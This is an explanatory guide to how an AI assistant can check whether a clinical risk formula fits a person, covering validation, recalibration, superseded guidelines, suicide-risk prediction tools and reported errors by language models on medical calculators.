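| Researchers validated it outside its development sample | All the accuracy figures come from the patients used to build it | Call it untested, and do not present its percentage as the person's chance |
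| It is calibrated where it will be used | Average predicted risk differs from the observed rate, or nobody has compared them | Correct or recalibrate it, or use it only to rank people |
| It is the current version | A recent guideline names a different formula or version | Use the current version with its own treatment thresholds |
| The user can obtain its inputs | A required measurement is missing | Ask for it, or use a formula that does not need it |
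| Its result could change a decision | Every possible result leads to the same action | Skip it, unless the user simply wants to know |

### Outcome, period and person

The daughter asked whether her father would survive his hospital stay, but CURB-65 predicts death within 30 days. The two outcomes are usually the same, although a patient can go home after a week and die in the third week. The assistant can still give her the 17% figure, as long as it describes it as the risk of death within 30 days.

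Other mismatches matter more. American guidelines now recommend the PREVENT equations for estimating the risk of heart attack and stroke. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, the outcome the equations predict leaves out procedures to reopen an artery in someone who has not had a heart attack or stroke. A woman who asks how likely she is to need a stent therefore can't get her answer from PREVENT.

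According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the equations apply only to people with no known artery disease whose LDL cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL. They give a 10-year risk for ages 30 to 79 and a 30-year risk for ages 30 to 59. They will probably underestimate the risk for a man who has already had a heart attack, because they describe people who have never had one.

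A person can also meet every stated condition and still belong to a group for which the formula works badly. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in outside tests for Black patients, veterans, disadvantaged groups and people with Medicaid or no insurance. It suggests that this is partly due to how the equations treat deaths from other causes, such as cancer and overdose, and argues that standard recalibration would not fix the problem. But *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with its predecessor in about 298,000 patients and found PREVENT well calibrated in all racial and ethnic groups. An assistant can learn about such problems only from validation studies, since the formula's stated conditions do not mention them.

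### A formula that travelled badly

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality*, built a formula to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for people with diabetes who have had a heart attack. It uses eight facts available on admission, including age, blood pressure and blood sugar. They developed it on 1,514 patients at a Beijing hospital, 90 of whom died in that period. They then applied it unchanged to 2,155 intensive-care patients in Boston.

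| Measure | Beijing | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died within 180 days | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.8% | 40.1% |
| AUC | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Calibration slope | 0.947 | 0.527 |
| Brier score | 0.045 | 0.203 |
| Brier score from giving everyone the average death rate | 0.056 | 0.193 |

The last row and Beijing's average predicted risk follow from the other results. In Boston, the formula still ranked patients much better than chance, but it predicted about 864 deaths and 563 occurred. Its Brier score was worse than if every patient had been given the local death rate of 26.1%.

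The calibration slope measures whether the differences between patients' predicted risks are the right size. Researchers find it by fitting a line that relates the formula's score to the logarithm of the odds of death. A slope of 1 means that the differences are as large as the formula implies. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so that high risks are too high and low risks too low compared with the average. With a slope of 0.527, if the formula implies that one patient's risk is four times another's, the real ratio is about 4 to the power 0.527, or 2.1. (Strictly, the formula compares death rates over time and the fitted line compares odds.)

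The slope does not measure whether predictions are too high overall. In Boston they were too high, and Zhao and colleagues found the largest overestimates among the patients with the highest predicted risks, where the slope error and the overall error both raise the predictions.

Tests on the Beijing patients had not revealed this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of those patients to estimate how far the formula had fitted accidental patterns. The resulting slope of 0.947 was close to ideal, but resampling one hospital's patients cannot show how patients elsewhere differ. The Boston patients were all in intensive care and were older, with lower blood pressure and worse blood results. An assistant asked about an intensive-care patient should notice that difference at the second check, before it looks at any accuracy figures.

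Another reason to hesitate over this formula is that it was no better than GRACE, an established score for heart attack patients, even on the Beijing patients used to build it. GRACE had an AUC of 0.875 in that group. Adding the new formula to GRACE raised the AUC to 0.889, and Zhao and colleagues do not suggest replacing GRACE.

The fall in AUC was larger than usual, at least compared with stomach cancer models. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a 2019 systematic review, found a median fall of 0.029 in the equivalent measure when researchers tested survival models on new patients. The largest fall was 0.290. But nobody had tested 81 of the 101 models on outside patients, and 24 of the 32 outside tests did not assess calibration, so an error like the one in Boston would have gone unnoticed for most of these models.

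### Correcting for a different base rate

An assistant can sometimes correct a prediction with simple arithmetic. Suppose researchers built a formula in a place where 20% of people have the outcome, and it gives someone a 30% risk. That person lives in a place where only 5% have the outcome, and nothing else differs between the two places.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in the first place, 200 have the outcome and 800 do not. The same recorded facts as this person's are shared by 30 of the 200 (15%) and 70 of the 800 (8.75%). Among 1,000 people in the second place, 50 have the outcome and 950 do not. Applying the same percentages gives 7.5 people with the outcome and about 83 without it who share these facts, so the risk for someone with these facts is 7.5 in 90.6, or about 8%.

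Odds make the calculation shorter:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Here the adjusted odds are 3/7 × (1/19 ÷ 1/4), or about 0.09, which is again a risk of about 8%. An assistant that reported the original 30% would overstate the risk more than threefold.

"Nothing else differs" is a demanding condition, because each recorded fact must be as common among people with the outcome in one place as in the other, and likewise among people without it. When this is false, the correction can make predictions worse, as it would for the heart attack formula. The death rate was 5.9% in Beijing and 26.1% in Boston, so the correction would multiply each patient's odds of death by about 5.6 and turn a prediction of 40% into 79%. But the original predictions were already too high. The Boston patients were sicker, and the formula had raised their predicted risks to reflect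 their blood pressure and test results, so the correction would count the same difference twice.

The correction is safer when the gap comes from something the formula does not include, such as better treatment. If a study reports both the average predicted risk and the observed rate, comparing them is a better guide than comparing base rates.

### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital with its own records can do more. It can calculate the formula's risk for past patients, look up what happened to them, and fit two numbers, *a* and *b*:

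log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds from the formula

The number *b* is the calibration slope, and *a* moves all the predictions up or down. The hospital then puts each new patient's prediction through the equation. This method, called logistic recalibration, could correct the Boston percentages but would leave the AUC at 0.744.

Xing, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction*, recommend the smallest change that works. If predictions are only too high or too low overall, the hospital can adjust the intercept, *a*, alone. If they are also too spread out or too close together, it needs to adjust the slope, *b*, as well. If the formula ranks patients poorly, the hospital needs to rebuild it more thoroughly.

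*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when a formula's development sample was small or came from a different population. Ebrahim tested samples of 100 and 500 in a simulation registered in October 2026, before the main run. The simulated patients had known true risks, so Ebrahim could measure the error in each prediction directly.

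Recalibrating with 100 patients usually made predictions less accurate. In one scenario, it increased a model's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even recalibrating with 500 patients could make predictions less accurate if the model was already based on 3,000 patients from the same population, because the small local sample added more noise than it removed.

Ebrahim also tried recalibration on real patients. Stroke models built in a setting where 80% of patients died or were left dependent had average errors of 20 to 22 points when used in a setting where 55% did. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the error to about 2 points. For sepsis, where the rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, recalibration cut the error from 12–14 points to about 3.

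The figure of 500 is best treated as a rule of thumb. The study tested no sample sizes between 100 and 500, and 500 patients provide only about 15 events when the outcome affects 3% of them. An assistant advising a hospital can recommend recalibration and help carry it out. The daughter has no such records, so an assistant can only look for a validation study from a similar hospital and tell her whether CURB-65 overestimated or underestimated deaths there.

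### Superseded formulas

The Pooled Cohort Equations, one of the two formulas in Han and colleagues' comparison with AI estimates, are now out of date in the United States. In March, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline and adopted the PREVENT equations. The two sets of equations rank people by risk about equally well, according to Guideline Central, but PREVENT is much better calibrated. It usually gives the same person a risk estimate 40% to 50% lower.

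The treatment thresholds changed too. Under the old guidance, a 10-year risk of 5% to 7.5% was borderline, and doctors recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at 7.5% or higher. Khan and Eaton report that the new borderline range is 3% to 5% and that treatment is recommended at 5% or higher.

Suppose the old equations put a man's risk at 6% and PREVENT puts it at 3.3%. Each result is borderline under the thresholds meant for it, so he and his doctor should discuss whether a statin makes sense. But an assistant that compares the old 6% with the new thresholds will tell him that guidelines recommend treatment. If it compares the new 3.3% with the old thresholds, it will tell him that his risk is low. The assistant needs to take the formula and the thresholds from the same guideline.

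A search may not reveal that a formula is out of date. Carter (2026), in *Hyperlipidemia*, a review for family doctors published in November, still recommends validated calculators "including" both PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations. Test questions for AI models can also rely on outdated formulas. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the 55 calculators in a benchmark of medical calculation. They raised concerns about 16, including four that guidelines had replaced but whose answers the benchmark still marks as correct. Only one person did this audit, and the researchers call it preliminary.

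The current version of a formula can also depend on the country. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. European guidance dropped its extra point for women in 2024, while American guidance from 2023 keeps it. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues want any calculator, whether a person or a machine runs it, to take the version as an explicit input. An assistant can likewise name the version and the guideline when it gives a result.

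A newer formula is not better for every question. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) followed 193,885 Californians who were not taking statins at the start. The table covers the people to whom each formula gave a 10-year risk between 7.5% and 10%.

| Formula | Average predicted risk | Observed, everyone | Observed, people who never took a statin |
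|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

PREVENT predicted risk well under ordinary care, where many people later start a statin. The older equations came closer to the risk of people who never took one, and that risk is arguably what someone deciding whether to start a statin wants to know.

However, the figures in the last column are probably too high. People counted as treated if they collected a statin at any time before a heart attack or stroke, so someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to collect one and leave the untreated group. This would make the older equations look more accurate for untreated people than they are. The result does not justify going back to those equations, but an assistant should explain that a PREVENT figure is not an estimate of a person's risk without treatment.

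A formula that is current in the United States may be inaccurate elsewhere, and even one developed in the person's own country needs a calibration check. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, about 65 heart attacks and strokes occurred among Chinese men for every 100 that the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted, and about 129 for every 100 that PREVENT predicted. China-PAR, which was developed in China, was closer for men, with 82 for every 100 predicted, but among women only 52 occurred for every 100 predicted.

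### Whether the result matters

A formula can fit a person and still give a result they have no use for. For example, guidelines recommend the strongest statin treatment a person can tolerate when their LDL cholesterol is 190 mg/dL or more, whatever their estimated risk, so calculating that risk first would only delay the advice. The problem is more serious with suicide risk, because official advice is against using prediction tools to decide who gets care.

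The daughter may be deciding whether to fly home tonight, or she may just want to know what to expect. Either is a good enough reason to give her the figure, even though she is not choosing her father's treatment.

### Finding the evidence

Users rarely name a formula, so an assistant has to turn their question into a search. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on requests that described a goal, such as assessing a patient's stroke risk, without naming a calculator. One system that had coped with named calculators did very badly on these requests, and on the hardest tasks it found no suitable formula. The researchers' own system did better. It first rewrites the request to state the clinical situation, the measurements involved and what the calculator should do. For the daughter's question, the search might be "death within 30 days, adult admitted with pneumonia,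 blood tests available".

In *AgentMD* (2025), an AI search of medical papers found 33,033 articles that might introduce a new risk score. With so many candidates, a current guideline is a better starting point than an open search, because its authors have already compared the main ones. Registries can also help. *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry* describes one that lists 1,083 models for heart and circulatory disease, with the population, inputs, outcome and accuracy of each, but the version it describes stops at March 2015.

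The assistant should then search for the formula's name with "external validation" and "calibration". In each study, it should check who the patients were, how many had the outcome, and how the average predicted risk compared with the observed rate.

It should also look these facts up even when it seems to remember them. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (2025), a system with access to documents and a calculator correctly answered 126 of 127 questions about predicting heart disease risk. GPT-4 alone answered 44% correctly and GPT-4o 50%. GPT-4 correctly answered none of the ten questions about which facts the risk score uses. Current models would probably do better, but any model would still need to look up guidelines published after its training ended.

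If the search finds no validation, the assistant should say so before it gives any number. It might write: "I found a formula for this, but no study that tested it on patients other than the ones used to build it. I can calculate it, but I wouldn't rely on the percentage." It should not claim that no such study exists, because its search may have missed one. If studies tested only how the formula ranks patients, the assistant can say that it seems to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients but that nobody appears to have checked its percentages. If a study found that the formula fails in people like the user, the assistant should say so and give the size and direction of the error. In all three cases, the observed rate among similar patients may be more useful than the formula's figure, if the assistant can find it.

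## Suicide risk: whether to use a prediction tool at all

A formula can pass most of these checks and still be wrong to recommend. OxSATS estimates the chance that someone who comes to hospital after self-harm will die by suicide within 6 or 12 months. *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* (Cockburn and Large, 2025) explains that its developers built and tested OxSATS on the records of 53,172 patients in Sweden. The formula uses 11 facts, such as age, sex and earlier self-harm, and has a free online calculator, so an assistant could produce a percentage in seconds. Yet the official advice in England is not to use such tools to predict suicide.

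### Official advice in England and the United States

NICE writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE's 2022 guidance on self-harm is that clinicians should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. It recommends that clinicians instead ask what each person needs and how to keep them safe, now and in the longer term.

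NICE's *Rationale and impact* gives the reasons. The guideline committee agreed that risk tools cannot accurately predict self-harm or suicide, and that using them to decide who gets care could lead to more self-harm and distress. It also objected that risk categories imply that a person's risk is fixed, when it changes.

NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, extends NICE's advice from people who have harmed themselves to everyone in mental health care, in hospital or in the community. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, NHS England calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable".

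American advice is more favourable to tools. *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) describes a 2024 guideline in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Department of Defense regard screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. The departments are more cautious about prediction models, because nobody has yet established how using them affects rates of suicide and self-harm.

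The VA's own practice goes further than NICE would allow. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that VA staff screen veterans with a short questionnaire and interview those who score above a cut-off. A table then links low, intermediate and high risk to particular kinds of treatment. An assistant should therefore find out where a clinician works before describing the official advice.

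### How well the tools predict suicide

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and type of study, and specificity from 91% to 95%.

The 82% comes from case-control studies, which compare selected people who had the outcome with selected people who did not. That design tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, average sensitivity was only 45% or 46%, so the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

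Sensitivity is this low partly because of the choice of cut-off. When a study reported several cut-offs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the 5% of people with the highest scores. A lower cut-off would flag more of the people who later die by suicide, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Even a fairly strong warning sign leaves the risk of suicide well below 50%, because suicide is rare. Spittal and colleagues put the suicide rate in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. If a tool flags someone and its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, about the highest average in the review, the odds become 20 to 98. That is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%.

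Among 1,000 such patients, 20 would die by suicide within a year. A tool with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95.5% has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would flag 9 of the 20 who die and about 44 of the 980 who do not. The other 11 deaths would occur among the 947 patients it did not flag. Their risk is about 1.2%, more than a hundred times the rate that Spittal and colleagues give for the general population. It would be a serious mistake to call these patients "low risk" and send them home without help.

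The same likelihood ratio gives very different results in other groups.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Risk after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

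The last row is less useful than it looks because, as Spittal and colleagues point out, clinicians mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is much lower. For example, 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They want everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm to have their needs assessed, and to get treatment for any risk factors that can change and aftercare that has been shown to work.

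Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They found 167 models, including many that did not use machine learning. Researchers had tested only 14 on outside data, and only 28 came with enough detail for others to use. But Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that five performed well in outside tests. One is OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicide attempts or suicide deaths within 90 days of a medical or mental health visit.

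Even these five have weaknesses. OxMIS overestimated risk when it predicted more than 5%, though this affected only 1.3% of patients in one test. Simon's models for suicide deaths overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among the 0.5% of visits with the highest predictions, the ones a hospital would be most likely to act on. Seena Fazel, one of the review's authors, also helped develop OxMIS.

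The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Spittal and colleagues assessed how well models separate people into two risk groups at a cut-off, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked mainly at ranking and calibration. A model can be well calibrated without identifying who will die, for example by assigning everyone the base rate as their risk.

### Whether using a tool improves outcomes

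A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. The father's CURB-65 result was also 17%, and a doctor would take it seriously. The American threshold for statins is even lower. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues that critics pay too much attention to positive predictive value, and that the right threshold for action depends on the clinical setting.

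Cockburn and Large reply that there is no equivalent of a statin for suicide, meaning a treatment with few side effects that doctors could give to everyone above a risk threshold. A high score might instead lead a nervous clinician to admit someone to hospital against their will, which could do harm. The value of a prediction therefore depends on what clinicians do in response, because being detained harms a wrongly flagged patient far more than a friendly phone call does.

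The VA has tried a mild response on a large scale. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has used 61 risk factors in health records to identify the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk, whom a clinician then contacts. Lauderdale and colleagues report that an evaluation found fewer suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions, and more completed appointments and safety plans. It found no change in the suicide rate, but it may have been too small to detect one. It compared veterans before and after the programme began, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

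A randomised trial of a prediction model in three American health systems, which Seyedsalehi and Fazel described as under way in early 2026, may provide stronger evidence. For now, the economic case rests on simulations. In one that Spittal and colleagues discuss, if the tool had a specificity of 95%, follow-up contact was worth its cost at a sensitivity of at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy at a sensitivity of at least 36%. The average model for predicting suicide meets both conditions. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would still fall below the cut-off and miss help that could have benefited them.

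### Whether a low score can justify less care

Cockburn and Large calculated OxSATS scores for eight invented patients. One is a 13-year-old girl who has stopped going to school and taken an overdose with suicidal intent. Her estimated risk of suicide within a year is 0.0%. She needs help whatever her score, and Cockburn and Large fear that a busy service would use a number like this to turn her away.

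There is also a statistical reason not to withhold care because of a low score. The Swedish patients received ordinary care, and some may have been at low risk because that care worked. Their death rate therefore doesn't show how many similar people would die without it.

*Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools* is a reply to Cockburn and Large by Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, who all helped to develop OxSATS. They defend its calibration and say that clinicians must be free to override the tool. But they agree with Cockburn and Large that nobody should use it to justify withdrawing treatment.

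A high score can restrict care too. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article, warns that services may postpone trauma treatment for people they label high risk, or deny them access to parts of the mental health system.

Whether to use a prediction tool is a harder question when a service cannot offer intensive help to everyone and has to set priorities. Clinicians now do this largely by judgement. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that denial of care is a serious concern, but note that nobody has tested whether tools cause more of it than current practice does.

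### The dispute over NICE's evidence

Seyedsalehi and Fazel mainly criticise NICE for basing firm advice on a review of only two studies. Both studies compared how well different professionals, such as psychiatrists and mental health nurses, predicted repeat self-harm using their own judgement. Neither compared outcomes of care with and without a prediction model. NICE had looked for evidence on whether tools improve outcomes, and its review left out the much larger literature on how accurately they predict. The committee said it relied mainly on its own expertise and experience, and it did not call for further research. Fazel declares an interest as a developer of several of the tools discussed.

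NICE does not seem to have replied directly, but other researchers have defended its position. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022) argue in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice* that studies have repeatedly shown traditional risk measures to be ineffective, and that a preoccupation with prediction can harm patients and clinicians. Spittal and colleagues reviewed many of the accuracy studies that NICE had left out and saw no reason to change the guidelines. These researchers also have a stake in the debate. Keith Hawton co-wrote the Spittal review, as did Nav Kapur, who led one of the two studies NICE used.

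The criticism of NICE's process is convincing, but it does not show that the tools help patients. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves oppose introducing tools before researchers have tested how they affect care. An assistant can tell an English clinician that NICE advises against these tools and that there is little evidence that they improve outcomes. It should not say that suicide is impossible to predict, because several models rank people by risk much better than chance.

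### Studies of AI risk ratings

Even if a clinician should not rely on a prediction tool, there is much weaker evidence for relying on an assistant's own reading of the case. Three recent studies compared AI ratings with human ratings, but none checked what later happened to the people involved.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from a German crisis chat service for young people. Four trained counsellors and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, checked each transcript for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The total determined the risk level. The model identified only 6% of the cases that the counsellors' ratings put at very high risk when the prompt contained no examples, and 31% when it did.

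Some of its reasoning was alarming. In one case, it noted that the person had confirmed having a suicide plan, then concluded that they had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

Lauderdale and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini descriptions of four fictional veterans and compared the models' ratings with those of 42 clinicians. The models tended to underrate the most urgent case and overrate the least urgent one. They also differed from one another, and ChatGPT-4o recommended hospitalizing all four veterans.

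*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on people's own accounts of past crises. The models often agreed with those people about how severe their situation had been, but did less well on suicide and self-harm than on partner violence or substance misuse.

These models are all old, and current ones may agree with experts much more often. But agreeing with experts would not show that they can predict suicide, because the experts may be wrong. Fazel and colleagues know of only one study of clinicians' predictions of suicide after self-harm, and its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Cockburn and Large explain that such figures are hard to interpret because clinicians try to protect the patients they are most worried about, and when they succeed, their predictions look wrong.

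Researchers have compared the predictions of models trained on health records with actual suicide deaths. One model in Spittal's review, TransformEHR, predicted suicide within 180 days among veterans treated in psychiatric hospitals. It flagged 45% of those who died by suicide, but only 1.6% of the people it flagged died that way. A general assistant that reads a few paragraphs has far less information and has not been tested in a comparable way.

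The base rate limits an AI estimate just as it limits a formula. If 2% of patients die by suicide, a positive result would need a likelihood ratio of about 50 for half of the flags to be correct. An assistant that flagged 45% of the patients who die by suicide would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 of the others.

NICE's objection to risk categories also applies to an AI system that calls someone "moderate risk". The label could falsely reassure a family or a tired doctor, just as a score could, and they would have no validation study to check.

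An assistant must still notice danger. If someone says they have a plan and intend to act tonight, the right response is to get help immediately, and no forecast is needed. The German study is worrying mainly because the model failed to respond properly to something the person had already said.

### Replies to a clinician, a relative and a person in distress

Suppose a doctor in an English emergency department asks for the OxSATS score of a 54-year-old man who has taken an overdose after separating from his partner, and wants to know whether he can go home. The assistant might write, "NICE advises against using a risk score to decide this. I can help you plan an assessment of his needs and safety instead." It could then suggest asking about the four subjects that Spittal and colleagues recommend building the assessment around: his history, the problems that could change, any difficult events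 coming up, and the people or things that help him cope. If he may be in immediate danger, the assistant should first urge the doctor to keep him safe and involve the mental health team.

A researcher, or a clinician whose service already uses OxSATS, may have good reason to want the number. Cockburn and Large got 3.0% for a patient like this one. The assistant can explain that about 97 in 100 people with that score would not die by suicide within a year, and that the figure comes from Swedish patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Sweden's suicide rate in 2012 was nearly twice the UK's, so the score may well be too high for an English patient. The assistant should add that a low score is never a reason to offer less care. An American clinician at the VA would need a different answer, starting with the VA's own screening process.

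A woman might ask, "My brother says everyone would be better off without him. How likely is he to kill himself?" The assistant should not give her a percentage or a risk category. It could reply, "I can't give you a reliable number, but what he said is serious. Is he safe right now, and is anyone with him?" If he has hurt himself, or seems about to, she should call emergency services and make sure he is not left alone, as long as it is safe to stay with him. Otherwise, she can ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, which will not put the idea in his head. She can also help put out of reach anything he might use to hurt himself, and contact his doctor or a crisis line with him today.

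If the user is the person in distress, the assistant should offer support before discussing any tools. It should respond warmly to what they have said, ask whether they are in immediate danger, and help them reach emergency services, someone nearby, or a crisis line such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK. It should keep the reply short and continue talking with them while they make contact, without working through a questionnaire to produce a score.

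They may still ask for their chances. The assistant could answer, "I can't predict that, and a score couldn't tell you what will happen. I'm really glad you told me. Who could be with you right now?" Cockburn and Large worry that a high score could make someone feel their death is already decided. A low one could make them feel nobody believes them, or that they have to get worse before anyone will help.

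## Collecting the inputs and calculating the score

A formula that fits the person still gives a wrong answer if the assistant enters the wrong facts or calculates badly. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, describes a note about a 51-year-old man whose blood creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL six days later in an emergency department. The task was to estimate his kidney function at the emergency visit. For a man, the Cockcroft-Gault formula is:

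creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine)

He weighed 49 kg, so the answer is 89 × 49 ÷ (72 × 2.0), or about 30 mL/min. The AI model GLM-4.7 used the outpatient creatinine, which gives about 61 mL/min. Doctors use this figure to set doses of drugs that the kidneys remove, so the mistake could lead to an overdose.

Units can cause similar mistakes. CURB-65's urea cut-off is 7 mmol/L, but American laboratories usually report blood urea nitrogen in mg/dL, where the equivalent cut-off is about 19.6. An assistant that compared a normal American result of 12 with 7 would wrongly add a point. An assistant could also recall an old version of the formula, make an arithmetic error, or guess a fact missing from the note.

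### Recalling the formula

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of these skills. It has 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that one of 55 medical calculators can answer. The model has to recall the rule, find the facts in the note and do the calculation. Point scores must match exactly, and most other numbers must be within 5%. GPT-4 got 21% right when it answered directly and 38% when it reasoned step by step. Adding a worked example for the same calculator raised this to 51%.

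Most of the difficulty was in remembering formulas. On a corrected version of the test with 1,100 cases, Krohn-Grimberghe gave models the text of each formula. GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 52% to 82%. GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the cases, rose from 36% to 85%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, tried the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V got wrong in its best run, and solved 140. If it would have solved the cases that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed only 29 of the 58 remaining errors to the model. The others were ambiguous or came from faults in the test.

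Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the test's calculators. One of them, a misspelled variable name, removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on one index, so a model that calculated this score correctly would have lost marks.

### Leaving the calculation to code

Models are much better at finding facts in a note than at calculating a complicated score from them. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven models read 30 invented outpatient notes in Portuguese and English. They had to list each patient's risk factors, calculate SCORE2 from memory and choose one of three European risk categories. They found the standard risk factors almost perfectly, but their agreement with a panel of cardiologists on the final category ranged from 0.40 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight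 clinicians who rated the same notes averaged 0.52. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

The researchers then used a spreadsheet to calculate SCORE2 from the facts each model had extracted. In the 20 cases where SCORE2 applied, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. GPT-5 Nano improved most, from 0.15 to 0.87. Some models had also given categories that didn't match their own percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its percentage in only 15 of 40 answers.

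These notes were short and tidy. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used real letters and reports from a German heart centre, covering 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with a badly narrowed heart valve. Six models calculated CHA2DS2-VASc for stroke risk, HAS-BLED for bleeding risk and EuroSCORE II for the risk of heart surgery. Specialists who reviewed the same documents set the correct scores. The table gives averages across the scores and, for the AI methods, across the models. The first column of figures again runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

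| Method | Agreement on risk category | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| AI reads with the help of published papers, code calculates | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| AI reads with expert-written instructions, code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Scores recorded by the treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The models could add up points on their own, and their CHA2DS2-VASc totals matched the points they had listed more than 97% of the time. EuroSCORE II is harder to calculate because it multiplies each fact by a weight and converts the sum into a probability with a logistic function. For five of the six models, the reported EuroSCORE II matched the score calculated from the model's own listed facts in at most 16% of patients.

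The second and third methods both used code, but the third produced the best result because of how its model read the records. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160, but models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. In the third method, experts had written a definition for each fact, and the model looked for one fact at a time. An assistant should likewise use the formula's own definitions when it reads the note.

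The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may have copied scores from earlier visits. An earlier version of the study, *Development of an LLM Pipeline Surpassing Physicians in Cardiovascular Risk Score Calculation*, also reports that the most accurate system barely beat the doctors on EuroSCORE II, with a typical error of 1.99 compared with 2.05 for the doctors.

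However, *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* found that language models calculated EuroSCORE II with a smaller average error than an algorithm did. Correct code makes no arithmetic mistakes, so the algorithm's larger error presumably came from its inputs or its programming.

### Errors that code does not prevent

An assistant can run a tested calculator or write a short program for the case. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared these options using Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, and gave it the correct formula and facts. The model got 91% of 440 cases right by doing the arithmetic itself and 99% by writing a program. A library of hand-written calculators got all 440 right, but it covered only 22 of the 55 formulas. When the model had to recall the formula and find the facts itself, its programs were right in only 45% of all 1,100 cases.

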